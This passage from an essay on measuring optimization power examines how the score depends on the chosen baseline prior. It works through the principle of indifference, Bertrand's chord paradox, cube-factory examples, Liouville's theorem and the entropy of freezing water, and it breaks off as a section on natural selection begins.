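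Yudkowsky's own example uses a short list of possibilities, the reorderings of the letters in a book. He says it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Every reordering keeps the book's letter counts, so this baseline gives the playwright no credit for them, whereas a flat prior over all strings of the same length would.

These baselines differ because they list different possibilities. But even agreeing on the possibilities would not determine the score, as the example of a factory that makes cubes shows.

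### One cube, three scores

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and asks for the probability that a cube's edge is 1 centimetre or less ("Indifference", in *Laws and Symmetry*, 1989). We can turn this into a scoring problem by letting the edges range from 0 to 1, ranking smaller cubes higher, and supposing that the factory delivers a cube with edge ½.

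| What the flat prior covers | Results at least as good | Baseline probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side, 0 to 1 | Up to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Area of face, 0 to 1 | Up to 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Volume, 0 to 1 | Up to 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

All three rows cover the same cubes, and a cube's side determines its area and volume. The scores differ because equal ranges of side correspond to unequal ranges of volume. Sides from 0 to ½ take up an eighth of the volume scale, and sides from ½ to 1 take up the rest. A flat prior over volume therefore makes large cubes much more probable than a flat prior over side does.

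This may matter little when comparing factories, because changing the variable only rescales the scores. A cube with side *s* scores −log₂ *s* under the side prior, twice that under the area prior and three times that under the volume prior. A cube with side ¼ therefore scores 2, 4 or 6 bits, depending on the prior, but always twice as much as a cube with side ½.

The analogy fails if larger cubes rank higher. A cube with side ½ still scores 1 bit under the side prior, but only 0.19 bits under the volume prior, because seven-eighths of the volume scale is at least as good. A cube with side ¾ scores 2 bits and 0.79 bits. That is twice the smaller cube's score under the side prior but about four times its score under the volume prior, so no single factor converts between the two scales any more. The volume prior, which gave the highest scores when smaller cubes ranked higher, now gives the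 lowest.

*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) runs into the same difficulty with Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which requires the system to move towards a target set that is small compared with the whole space of configurations. The paper points out that an arbitrary space has no canonical notion of size. In a comment under the post, one of the four researchers who wrote it adds that the definition often seems intuitive mainly because the target is narrow, and that many ways of measuring a space depend on how one has chosen to describe it. The cubes with sides up to ½, for example, make up half of the space if it is measured by side length, but an eighth if it is measured by volume.

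The post also raises a puzzle about measuring a target's size by its probability. If an observer already knows that a good maker of small cubes is at work, small cubes are likely, so the target is no longer small. The baseline therefore has to be calculated as if no such maker were present. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory might then use the principle of indifference to assign probabilities.

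### The principle and its early uses

Van Fraassen, following the historian Ian Hacking, traces the first theoretical discussion of the principle to a 1678 memorandum by Leibniz, who held that equally possible cases are equally probable and that metaphysics could prove this. Pierre-Simon Laplace later defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally uncertain about each case. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921. In his version, alternatives are equally probable relative to our knowledge if we know of no reason to assert one rather than another. *Ignorance and Equiprobability* (Odegard 2010) points out that Keynes used the name for three different principles, and that this one is Bernoulli's older principle of non-sufficient reason.

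Scientists used flat priors to measure how remarkable a result is long before anyone talked about optimization. In prize-winning work for the Academy of Sciences in Paris in the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli noted that the orbits of the six known planets all lie within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. If every angle were equally likely, each orbit would have a one in twelve chance of lying so close, and all six would have a chance of about one in three million, or 21.5 bits. Bernoulli concluded that chance could not explain the alignment.

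Bernoulli could instead have assumed that each orbit's axis, the line at right angles to the orbit, is equally likely to point to any of several equal areas of sky. The chance that an axis falls within 7.5 degrees of the sun's own is then about one in 117, because a small circle around a pole covers very little of a sphere, and the six planets score 41.2 bits. Either figure supports Bernoulli's conclusion, but the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 850,000, so a flat prior can be good enough to dismiss chance and still be useless for measuring how much has to be explained.

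Van Fraassen finds an ambiguity in arguments of this kind. The equal probabilities might be right for somebody who has no information about the physical situation, or they might follow from a substantial assumption that certain causes are absent. Leibniz could treat these as the same because he believed that God does nothing without a sufficient reason. The difference matters for measuring optimization because the baseline distribution is meant to describe what the factory would produce if nobody were steering it, rather than an observer's ignorance of how it works.

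The principle does have one famous success. The naturalist Buffon considered a needle dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines, say two needle-lengths apart. If every angle and every distance from the nearest line are equally likely, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32, and experiments agree closely with this. But if we spread the probability evenly over how far the needle reaches towards the line, instead of over its angle, we get the wrong answer, ¼.

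A flat prior over the angle works because the problem looks the same when the floor is rotated. Equal ranges of angle stay equal after a rotation, while equal ranges of reach do not. The symmetry alone doesn't show that real needles land at all angles equally often. They do because people who drop them without looking favour no direction. We know nothing comparable about the cube factory.

### Random chords and lists that divide

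The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a set of problems in 1888 that he thought showed the principle could not handle infinitely many possibilities. In the best known, the task is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. There are at least three ways to answer.

- Spread the probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre. The chord is longer if this distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
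- Fix one end of the chord and spread the probability for the other end evenly around the circle. The chord is longer if the other end lands in the third of the circle directly opposite, so the answer is 1/3.
- Spread the probability for the chord's midpoint evenly over the disc. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

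A machine built to draw long chords that produces one exactly as long as the triangle's side would score 1, 1.6 or 2 bits.

Each flat prior in the cube example at least covered a quantity that people commonly use to describe a cube, but a chord isn't a quantity. Shackel argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the set of chords has no natural measure of size, and that the principle needs such a measure to assign probabilities in any continuous space. Given one, it assigns equal probabilities to sets of equal size.

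Shackel thinks he can rule out the midpoint method because it gives the diameters a total probability of zero, although together they cover the whole disc. But the other two methods also give the diameters probability zero, since a chord is a diameter only if its distance from the centre is exactly 0, or if its second end is exactly opposite its first. The objection would therefore rule out all three methods, so it does not narrow down the three answers.

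In 1994 the philosopher Louis Marinoff gave the natural reply that Bertrand had asked several questions at once. He distinguished seven, each with a definite procedure for drawing the chord and a definite answer. For a real chord-drawing machine, he is surely right that one should find out how it draws. But van Fraassen had already pointed out that this reply gives up the principle of indifference. The principle was meant to fill in what the question leaves out, so it isn't needed once somebody has said which variable to spread the probability over.

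Treating the variables indifferently doesn't settle the baseline, because the result depends on which variables are counted. For the cubes, averaging the three baseline probabilities gives 7/24, or 1.8 bits. Adding the cube's diagonal, which is proportional to its side, as a fourth variable changes the average to 11/32 and the score to 1.5 bits. Shackel considers a more abstract form of this strategy and finds that it leads to a vicious regress, because it requires a flat prior over the possible priors, and there are many ways to choose that too.

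Keynes knew about these problems and tried to contain them by restricting the principle to indivisible alternatives, those that can't be split into further alternatives of the same kind. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) repeats one of his examples. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle gives each a probability of 1/3, but merging Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles raises the probability of France to 1/2.

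Splitting a possibility can also reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers two options whose value depends on which of two states the world is in. The first option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the second option is worth 1 and 7. With equal weights on the states, they average 5 and 4, so the first option wins. Splitting the second state into two duplicates and giving all three states equal weight changes the averages to 4 and 5, so the second option wins.

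For the ten-part product, the restriction to indivisible alternatives rules out treating "correctly assembled" and "wrongly assembled" as equally likely, because there are millions of ways to assemble the product wrongly. But it doesn't settle whether the answer is 21.8 bits or 33.2 bits, because every item on both lists already specifies where every part is and so can't be divided further.

It can't be applied to the cubes, because any range of sides can be cut in half. One could cut the range into a million equal slices and treat these as indivisible, but someone else could do the same with volumes, and the factory would again score either 1 bit or 3, depending on which slices were used. The statisticians Kass and Wasserman suggest using scientific judgment to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the problem. That is good practical advice, but it requires knowing something about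 the problem.

### Lists without an end

Some of a factory's results are whole numbers with no upper limit, such as the number of defects in a car. No ordinary flat prior covers all the whole numbers, because their probabilities would have to be equal and add up to 1. The total is infinite if each probability is positive and zero if each is zero.

This argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of separate cases must add up to the probability of the whole. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti thought nobody had properly justified this rule. Without it, each number can have probability zero while all of them together have probability 1. Shackel notes that giving up the rule is also a way to avoid Bertrand's paradox, though he thinks the drawbacks may be too great.

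A flat prior over infinitely many possible counts does not work as a baseline for measuring optimization. If fewer defects are better, only finitely many results are at least as good as the actual one. Their total probability is zero, so even a car with a million defects would get an infinite score. If more is better, as with the number of cars built in a day, the results at least as good as the actual one always have total probability 1, so every factory would score zero.

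Adding a ceiling restores an ordinary flat prior, but the score then depends on the ceiling. A factory that builds 500 cars scores about 1 bit if the possibilities run from 1 to 1,000, and less than a thousandth of a bit if they run to a million.

### Invariance and maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the most determined attempt to rescue the principle. He thought it dangerous to judge directly which events are alike. He proposed asking instead which changes to a problem leave it essentially the same, and choosing a prior that those changes don't affect.

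For Bertrand's problem, Jaynes imagined someone tossing straws onto a circle. The problem doesn't specify the circle's exact size or position, so the probabilities should stay the same if the circle is moved slightly. Jaynes proved that this requirement alone determines the answer. The chord's distance from the centre must have a flat distribution, which gives a probability of 1/2 that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle.

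Shackel accepts this answer as correct for straws but argues that Bertrand's question is broader. The proof pairs each chord in one circle with the chord that the same straight line cuts in another. Straws produce such pairs, but a machine that picks two random points on the rim of a single circle does not.

For cubes, the relevant change is one of scale. Suppose that the range of sides from *a* to *b* should get the same weight as the range from *ka* to *kb*, for any positive number *k*. The only measure that satisfies this, apart from a constant multiple, is

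weight of the range from *a* to *b* = log *b* − log *a*

This is the log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, so sides from ¼ to ½ count as much as sides from ½ to 1. It removes the conflict between side, area and volume, because squaring or cubing a length multiplies its logarithm by 2 or 3, and this factor cancels when the probability is calculated. In van Fraassen's example, a cube has a side between 1 and 3 centimetres. The probability that the side is at most 2 centimetres is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The probability that a face has an area of at most 4 square centimetres, given a range of 1 to 9, is also 0.63.

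The method fails for the factory in the table because its range starts at zero. A side of length 1 can be halved endlessly without reaching 0, and the method gives every halving the same weight. The total weight is therefore infinite and the distribution cannot be normalized, which means that no multiplying factor will make the probabilities add up to 1. The objection to a flat prior over the whole numbers applies here too, because the halvings also form an endless list.

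The remedy is a smallest possible side, but then the score depends on it. With the same cube of side ½:

| Smallest possible side | Score if smaller is better | Score if larger is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 0.000001 | 0.07 bits | 4.3 bits |

Supplying this limit requires some knowledge of the machinery, which an engineer could get by finding the smallest piece it can cut.

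The argument for scale invariance also has a weakness. Jaynes imagined two people who use different units and are both completely ignorant, and inferred that they must have the same distribution. Norton replies that they know how their units are related. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, one of them will always get a number sixty times larger, so they are not in the same state of knowledge. A flat prior also stays flat when the units change, since a flat distribution from 0 to 1 metre is flat from 0 to 100 centimetres. Excluding it requires the stronger assumption that no size is special, which is false for a factory that cannot make anything over a metre.

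Mixtures cause further trouble. In a puzzle from Richard von Mises, a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 cubic centimetre of each, and the question is how likely it is that at least half is water. A log-uniform distribution over the water's share of the total gives 0.27, while one over the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. Van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing this, and reports that Jaynes conceded that the ambiguity remained.

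Jaynes also promoted the principle of maximum entropy, which MacDermott and colleagues used to build their measure of goal-directedness. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. The principle adjusts a flat prior to fit whatever is known, so it partly addresses the 2012 complaint that people usually know more than the number of outputs.

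Suppose the factory's records show that the machine makes cubes with an average side of ¼ when nobody is tending it. Maximum entropy with a flat prior over side gives a probability of 0.86 that an untended machine does at least as well as side ½, so a cube of that size scores 0.22 bits. With a flat prior over volume, the probability is 0.94 and the score is 0.09 bits. Knowing the average side reduces the disagreement between the two baselines from 2 bits to 0.13, which does more to settle the score than any of the arguments about symmetry.

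However, maximum entropy cannot choose the starting point. In a continuous space the sum becomes an integral, −∫ *p* log₂ *p*, and its value depends on the variable. The flat prior over side has an entropy of 0 when calculated in terms of side. In terms of volume, the same distribution has an entropy of −1.3 bits, and the flat prior over volume has the maximum instead. A commenter on *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* proposed using entropy in place of the size of the target, and the reply pointed this out. It added that relative entropy, the usual fix, compares the distribution with an underlying measure that someone has to choose. Without other information, maximizing relative entropy just returns that measure.

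### White's defence and Norton's alternative

The philosopher Roger White argues that critics abandoned the principle of indifference too quickly. His opponents hold that someone who has no idea whether a claim is true should have no precise degree of belief in it, only an interval such as 0 to 1. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) reports the argument he gave in a talk.

1. You have no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows takes a fair coin, writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, and puts whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads.
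2. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so the claim is now true exactly if the coin landed heads.
3. Seeing the claim face up told you nothing about whether the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads is still 1/2. The claim must therefore have probability 1/2 as well.
4. Seeing it face up also told you nothing about whether the claim is true. Your degree of belief in it should not have changed, so it should have been 1/2 from the start.

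The cubes show that the argument cannot hold for every claim about which one is ignorant. It would give probability 1/2 to the side being at most 1/2, and also to the face area being at most 1/2, which means a side of at most about 0.71. The probability of a side between 0.5 and 0.71 would then be zero. White therefore has to limit the argument to claims for which the evidence really is balanced between the claim and its denial. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines his defence of indifference principles at length and concludes that it does not succeed.

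White's reply to the cube paradox itself is more persuasive. Suppose the evidence favours neither half of the range of sides. Cubes with sides up to ½ are the same cubes as those with areas up to ¼, so the evidence supports "area up to ¼" exactly as well as "area from ¼ to 1". Suppose the evidence also favours none of the four quarters of the range of areas. Then it supports "area up to ¼" exactly as well as "area from ¼ to ½". Together, these imply that it supports "area from ¼ to ½" exactly as well as "area from ¼ to 1", although the second range contains the first. This absurd result follows without any assumption about probabilities, so White concludes that the mistake was to think the evidence was balanced in both ways, and that the principle of indifference is not to blame.

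Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. On his view, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in everything that is neither certain nor impossible, including a range and every part of it. These degrees of belief can't be probabilities, because the probability of a range is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton therefore keeps the principle of indifference, which he regards as close to a platitude, and gives up the assumption that beliefs must be probabilities.

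His best evidence is a version of the wine puzzle in which neither description is privileged. The ratio of water to wine is between ½ and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is also between ½ and 2. A flat prior over the first ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that there is at least as much wine as water, and a flat prior over the second gives 2/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other, so there is no hidden reason to prefer one of them. This is a problem for White, who would have to say that the evidence is not balanced over at least one of the descriptions, even though the two match in every respect.

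For scoring a factory, it makes little difference whether White or Norton is right. If White is right, the principle is consistent but applies only where the evidence is balanced, and someone still has to work out where that is. Schwarz identifies the same difficulty with the cube factory in *Simplicity and indifference*, where he writes that the tricky part is explaining which similarities between possibilities justify giving them equal probability. If Norton is right, an ignorant observer has no baseline probability to take the logarithm of.

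One compromise is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, describes attempts to rehabilitate the principle in this way. A set that contains the three flat priors would score the cube at between 1 and 3 bits, a range that reflects the differences between them. A set that contains every possible distribution would allow any score from zero upwards. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* holds that the principle's validity is still undecided, because nobody has proved whether a consistent set of constraints could link all the mathematical descriptions of the same events. A solution is therefore still possible, but there is no score to use until someone finds one.

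### Choosing the variable

A flat prior over a cube's side length therefore depends on a choice of variable. Ignorance alone can't justify that choice, because someone who knows nothing about the factory has no more reason to spread probability evenly over side lengths than over volumes. Norton argues more generally that equal probabilities are proper only when we know enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities.

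Sometimes people know enough about the factory to choose a prior. Suppose it saws its cubes from a block, and the stop that sets the cut's length slides freely along a rail when nobody holds it. A flat prior over side is then a plausible description of the untended machine, and the 1-bit score measures what the operator added. If the factory instead pours molten iron from a tap that closes at random moments, a flat prior over volume is more plausible and the score is 3 bits. Both priors are claims about machinery, so anyone can check them by letting the machine run untended for a day and measuring the cubes. The cubes may well not follow a flat distribution over anything.

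Without such knowledge, a flat prior can still serve as a convention. If everyone scored cubes by −log₂ of the side, comparisons between factories would be consistent. But the score would no longer measure how surprising the cube would be without an optimizer, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from it, and it could not serve as evidence of an optimizer.

The better-founded scores also have a limit. Their baseline leaves the saw and the tap in place, so they measure the operator's contribution but not that of the people who designed and built the equipment. Scoring the whole factory would require a baseline without the machinery, but then there would be no basis for choosing between side and volume as the variable. For a box of gas, physicists who treat equal volumes of phase space as equally probable can appeal to the laws of motion to justify their choice.

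## A box of gas and a tray of ice

Phase space is the set of all exact states, or microstates, that a physical system could be in. A microstate of a gas gives the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every molecule. Each molecule needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so a gas of *n* molecules has a phase space with 6*n* dimensions, and each microstate is one point in it.

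Nobody can measure a microstate, so people describe the gas by quantities they can measure, such as pressure, temperature or how much of the gas is in each half of the box. Such a description is a macrostate. Swapping two identical molecules changes the microstate but not the macrostate (*Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023), so each macrostate covers a whole region of phase space.

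An isolated gas keeps the same total energy. Its standard baseline in statistical mechanics, the physics that explains bulk matter by the motion of its particles, is the microcanonical measure. This is a flat prior over the particles' positions and momenta, restricted to a very thin band of energies around that total. Equal volumes of positions and momenta within the band have equal probability.

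Suppose the box contains 100 molecules, far enough apart that the forces between them hardly matter, and an ordering ranks states by how many molecules are in the left half. Each molecule has as much room on the left as on the right, so microstates with every molecule on the left fill 1/2^100 of the volume of state space. A process that gets them all there scores 100 bits. The baseline probability of at least 60 being on the left is 2.8 percent, so a process that gets exactly 60 there scores 5.1 bits.

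These scores are entropies in different units. The entropy of a macrostate is

*S* = *k* ln *W*

where *W* is the volume of its region and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume lowers the entropy by *k* ln 2 and adds one bit to the score, so anyone who knows how much a process lowered a system's entropy can convert the figure into bits.

### Why position and momentum

In the cube factory example, there was no way to choose between a prior flat over side length and one flat over volume. The gas seems to present the same problem, because a flat prior over momentum is not flat over energy. In *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) use this to reject the argument that equal weights are right simply because nobody can see the microstate. They ask, "uniform with respect to which variables?"

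The laws of motion help to answer this. Suppose a batch of balls of mass 1 has starting positions between 0 and 1 and downward momenta between 1 and 2, and gravity adds 10 units of momentum to each. The momenta now run from 11 to 12, still a range of 1. The faster balls have pulled ahead, so on a graph of position against momentum the batch has changed from a square to a slanted parallelogram with the same area. Kinetic energy, which here is half the square of the momentum, ran from 0.5 to 2 at the start and now runs from 60.5 to 72. On a graph of position against kinetic energy, the area has therefore grown from 1.5 to 11.5, although no ball has joined or left the batch.

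Liouville's theorem extends the first result to any system that obeys Hamilton's equations, a general form of the laws of motion without friction. If *H* is the total energy, each position *q* changes at the rate ∂*H*/∂*p*, and the matching momentum *p* changes at the rate −∂*H*/∂*q*. The rate at which a small region of phase space expands is the sum, over all such pairs, of

∂/∂*q* (∂*H*/∂*p*) − ∂/∂*p* (∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0

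The two terms always cancel, so a region can change its shape but not its volume. If a gas has a flat distribution over positions and momenta at noon, it will still have one at midnight. A distribution that is flat over positions and energies generally does not stay flat as forces act, so anyone who proposed one would have to say at what moment it holds and why they chose that moment.

Opinions differ on how much this stability proves. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that stability is the only defensible reason for measuring states by Liouville's volume, and that no other measure is stable. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, agrees that a measure of states should be stable but argues that this requirement alone is too weak. If nothing in a system ever moves, every distribution is stable. Baldovin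 and colleagues point out that even in a moving gas, any distribution whose density depends only on the energy is stable. The two positions are compatible if the measure has to be stable under every possible set of forces, a requirement that only Liouville's volume meets. For one particular system, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each energy should get.

Werndl also gives an example where the stable distribution isn't flat, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If the starting numbers are spread evenly, a quarter of them are above ¾, but half are above ¾ after one step. The distribution that the rule leaves unchanged puts a third of the probability above ¾. So the gas has a stable flat prior because of the particular laws it obeys, and a process with different laws may not have one.

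### Time and typicality

Ludwig Boltzmann, one of the founders of statistical mechanics, proposed a further link between volume and probability. Under his ergodic hypothesis, if the microstates at a given energy are divided into small cells of equal size, the system eventually passes through every cell and spends the same amount of time in each. In the modern version, the system spends a third of its time, in the long run, in a region with a third of the volume. If this holds for the gas, then 100 bits measures how often the right half of the box is empty. Even if the molecules took up a completely new arrangement every nanosecond, this would happen about once every 40 trillion years on average.

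Many systems are not ergodic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ideal gas among them, along with solids, whose molecules oscillate around fixed positions and so reach only a small part of the phase space at their energy. *Invariant Measures in Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) acknowledges such failures and constructs the microcanonical measure directly, recovering the standard results from the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. This makes the mathematics more rigorous and ties the measure to a very successful theory, but it doesn't explain why the theory succeeds.

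Another defence relies on typicality. *Probability as typicality* counts a set of microstates as typical if it takes up nearly all the volume. In almost all microstates of a large gas, the molecules are spread evenly through the box, which is supposed to explain why a gas released from one half fills the whole. This argument seems to need only a rough idea of how large a set is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) claims that any measure agrees with Liouville's about which behaviour is typical, as long as it is absolutely continuous with respect to Liouville's, meaning that it gives probability zero to any region without volume.

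That tolerance is a problem for anyone who wants a score. If a second prior gives each molecule a 60 percent chance of being on the left, finding all 100 there is still extremely improbable, but the score is 74 bits instead of 100. The claim that the priors agree is also too strong. In a large gas, the flat prior makes an even split typical and the second makes a 60–40 split typical, although each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Absolute continuity guarantees only that they agree on which events have probability exactly 0 or 1.

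Werndl's own justification has the same limit. She requires a measure to be stable and to fit the ways people could prepare a gas. She assumes that nobody can prepare one precisely enough to give a region of zero volume a positive probability, and that no extended region can be ruled out in advance. From these assumptions she proves that the microcanonical measure qualifies, and that any other qualifying measure agrees with it about which sets have probability 1. Her weaker notion of typicality allows small exceptions, but it too is about what nearly always happens, so neither version is enough to justify the exact figure of 100 bits.

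Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, distinguishes three explanations based on typicality and rejects two because they leave out the system's dynamics. He has a good point, since a region's size doesn't by itself make anything move into it. Others don't think the explanation needs more dynamics, and the dispute continues.

Physicists also disagree about whether the equal weights describe the gas or our ignorance of it. Jaynes thought they describe our ignorance, and he considered ergodicity irrelevant. Baldovin and colleagues prefer Nico van Kampen's view that a system's physics, not our lack of information, determines the starting probabilities. In their example, a cup holds ice and water at 0°C, and our uncertainty about how much of the ice has melted adds nothing to the entropy of the cup's contents. *Grand-Canonical Typicality*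 (2026) likewise argues that the quantum version of the flat measure does not express insufficient knowledge, since most quantum states in the energy range look like thermal equilibrium. But "most" already depends on the measure, so this result follows from the flat prior and gives little independent reason to adopt it.

A half-melted ice cube shows another limit of the flat prior. Under this prior, the cube will very probably go on melting. But because the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, the cube was also very probably *more* melted a few minutes ago and has been growing since. To avoid this conclusion, the philosopher David Albert adds the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. For measuring optimization, this means that the unoptimized world is not in equilibrium. A hot star in cold space would be extremely improbable under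 a flat prior over everything, even though producing one takes no optimization.

### Scoring the ice

A tray of water in a freezer reliably turns into ice, so freezing is an optimization process under an ordering that ranks ice above liquid water. A mole of water is 18 grams, a little more than a tablespoon, and gives off about 6,010 joules when it freezes at 0°C. Dividing that heat by the temperature, 273 kelvin, gives the entropy the water loses, 22 joules per kelvin. One bit per molecule is 5.76 joules per kelvin for a mole, so the water loses 3.8 bits per molecule. A mole has 6 × 10^23 molecules, so freezing it scores about 2 × 10^24 bits.

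A chess program scores far less. If it picks the best of 35 legal moves 40 times in a game, it gets 5.1 bits per move, or about 205 bits per game. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to optimize every game separately, even though its programmers did their work only once. Even if each game counts in full and the program plays one every second, it will need about 350 trillion years to match the ice.

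This score counts only the water. The 6,010 joules go into the freezer's air, and if the air is at −18°C (255 kelvin), its entropy rises by more than the water's falls.

| What the boundary includes | Change in entropy | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The water | −22 joules per kelvin | −2.3 × 10^24 |
| The water and the cold air | +1.6 joules per kelvin | +1.6 × 10^23 |

The freezer's motor then moves the heat into the kitchen and adds some of its own, so the total entropy rises further. With the wider boundary, freezing has taken the system into a larger region of phase space, so there is no drop in entropy to count as optimization. Moving the boundary changed the score of the program on a cable from 3 bits to 11, but here it reverses the score's sign.

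The score also depends on which energies the prior covers. If it covers only the energy of the ice, nearly all the microstates are ice, so the ice scores about zero. If it covers only the energy the water had as a liquid, none of the microstates are ordinary ice at 0°C, so the score is infinite. The 2 × 10^24 bits come from a flat prior over all energies up to that of the liquid. Baldovin and colleagues mention that physicists sometimes calculate entropy from this larger volume, and for big systems it usually makes no difference. But using it as a baseline requires a weight for each energy, which Liouville's theorem doesn't supply.

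### Counting only what the ordering cares about

Yudkowsky anticipated the problem of waste heat. In his example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of entropy from the switch and must add at least one bit elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Since we care about the switch, not the photon, the world now ranks higher in our preferences even though its total entropy has not fallen. He adds that if preferences didn't separate the variables we care about from the rest, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible.

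This is a good answer to the change of sign. Someone who wants ice for a drink doesn't care how the molecules behind the freezer are moving, so their entropy shouldn't count against the ice. But this answer doesn't make the score any smaller. The ordering ranks all the microstates of ice equally, but the baseline still counts them, and they still fill only about 1 part in 2^(2 × 10^24) of the volume. Getting a small score would require putting equal weights on "frozen" and "liquid" themselves. The ice would then score 1 bit, like the switch, but nothing in mechanics supports those weights.

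Another of Yudkowsky's conditions keeps the ice from counting as a mind. He thinks we should describe a system as pursuing a goal only if there is no better description that leaves goals out. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying it wants heads, and water that freezes below its freezing point without saying it wants to freeze. This condition limits when we talk about goals, but it doesn't change the ice's score. In a comment under the post, he says that one mind may solve a problem as easily as water runs downhill while another can't solve it. On that view, water's enormous score can stand even though water freezes easily, so the score is a poor guide to anything like intelligence.

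### Measuring against a simpler system

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's measure, a commenter suggested replacing the single baseline with a series of increasingly capable systems and measuring what each adds to the previous one's distribution of results. The commenter was thinking of thermodynamics, because an action that involves it can look very powerful when compared with a uniform distribution over microstates.

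The method works well for chess. A program that plays random legal moves gives off roughly the same heat as a strong one on the same computer. If the random program is the baseline, the heat cancels out, leaving about 205 bits per game. Freezers are just as easy to compare. If a plain freezer produces clear ice in one tray out of eight and a better one always does, the better one scores 3 bits.

Using a simpler system as the baseline is less helpful for comparing a freezer with a chess program. The obvious simpler system for a freezer is the same cabinet unplugged, at room temperature, where the probability that the water will be frozen is about 1 in 2^(10^23). The freezer's score is still enormous because the unplugged cabinet does not freeze water. Somebody could choose a baseline that already freezes water, but they would have to explain why it is the right comparison.

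The scores for each step may not add up either, as the commenter warned. Suppose results can be poor, good or excellent. System A gets at least a good result a quarter of the time and an excellent one once in a thousand tries. System B always gets at least a good result and gets an excellent one half the time, while system C always gets an excellent one. A good result from B scores 2 bits against A, and C scores 1 bit against B. But C scores 10 bits against A, far more than the 3-bit sum of the two steps. The method is therefore best for stating what one system adds to another that people already understand. It no longer depends on a flat prior, except perhaps at the bottom of the series.

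### When energy leaves the system

The box of gas gives a reason to doubt that the success of the flat prior in physics supports flat priors elsewhere, such as one over the temperatures of a room or the number of cars that a factory builds. The number of molecules in the left half can be anything from 0 to 100. A flat prior over these 101 counts gives 6.7 bits for getting all the molecules into the left half, whereas a flat prior over phase space gives 100 bits. Accepting the physicists' prior means rejecting the flat prior over counts, because far more microstates have 50 molecules on the left than have 100.

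The support from Liouville's theorem also disappears when a system loses energy to its surroundings. Suppose a bowl of soup cools in a 20°C kitchen, its excess temperature halving every hour, and the prior on its temperature at noon is flat from 20 to 84°C. At noon, a temperature within one degree of the kitchen's has a probability of 1 in 64 and scores 6 bits. By six o'clock, the soup is within one degree whatever its starting temperature, so the same result scores nothing. The theorem still holds for the soup and kitchen together, because the motions of the air molecules make up for the soup's narrowing range, but a baseline defined only over the soup's temperature leaves those molecules out.

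For systems that exchange energy with surroundings at a fixed temperature *T*, physicists have a distribution that weights each microstate of energy *E* in proportion to e^(−*E*/*kT*), so it is not flat across energies. In a freezer at −18°C, this distribution makes ice practically certain and gives it a score of zero. If the ordering preferred liquid water, staying liquid would score about 1.6 × 10^23 bits. Yet very clean water can stay liquid at that temperature for a long time because no ice crystal has started to form. This baseline is better than a flat one, but it describes only the state the water would eventually settle into. Scoring the water after an hour requires knowing how fast it freezes.

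Many open systems never settle into equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general theorem guarantees that a system's surroundings will drive it to equilibrium, and that they may drive it into some other state. A car factory stays far from equilibrium as long as steel and electricity keep arriving, whether its managers are good or bad, so physics gives no reason to treat its possible daily outputs as equally likely.

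## Natural selection

A flat prior over possible genomes has no more basis in physics than a flat prior over a factory's possible outputs. But biologists know a good deal about how DNA changes without selection, so we can check the flat prior for genomes against a baseline built from measured rates.

DNA is a chain of bases of four kinds, written A, C, G and T. Copying errors, or mutations, keep changing the sequence. Most new mutations soon disappear because their few carriers happen to leave no descendants, but some become fixed, meaning they spread until every member of the population carries them. A mutation can become fixed by chance alone, but selection makes this more likely for mutations that help their carriers reproduce and less likely for harmful ones. An organism's genotype is its DNA sequence, and its phenotype is whatever the sequence gives rise to, such as the shape of a protein.

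### Three candidates for the output

The proposer of random outputs in the 2012 exchange suggested three ways to score natural selection, each with a different output.

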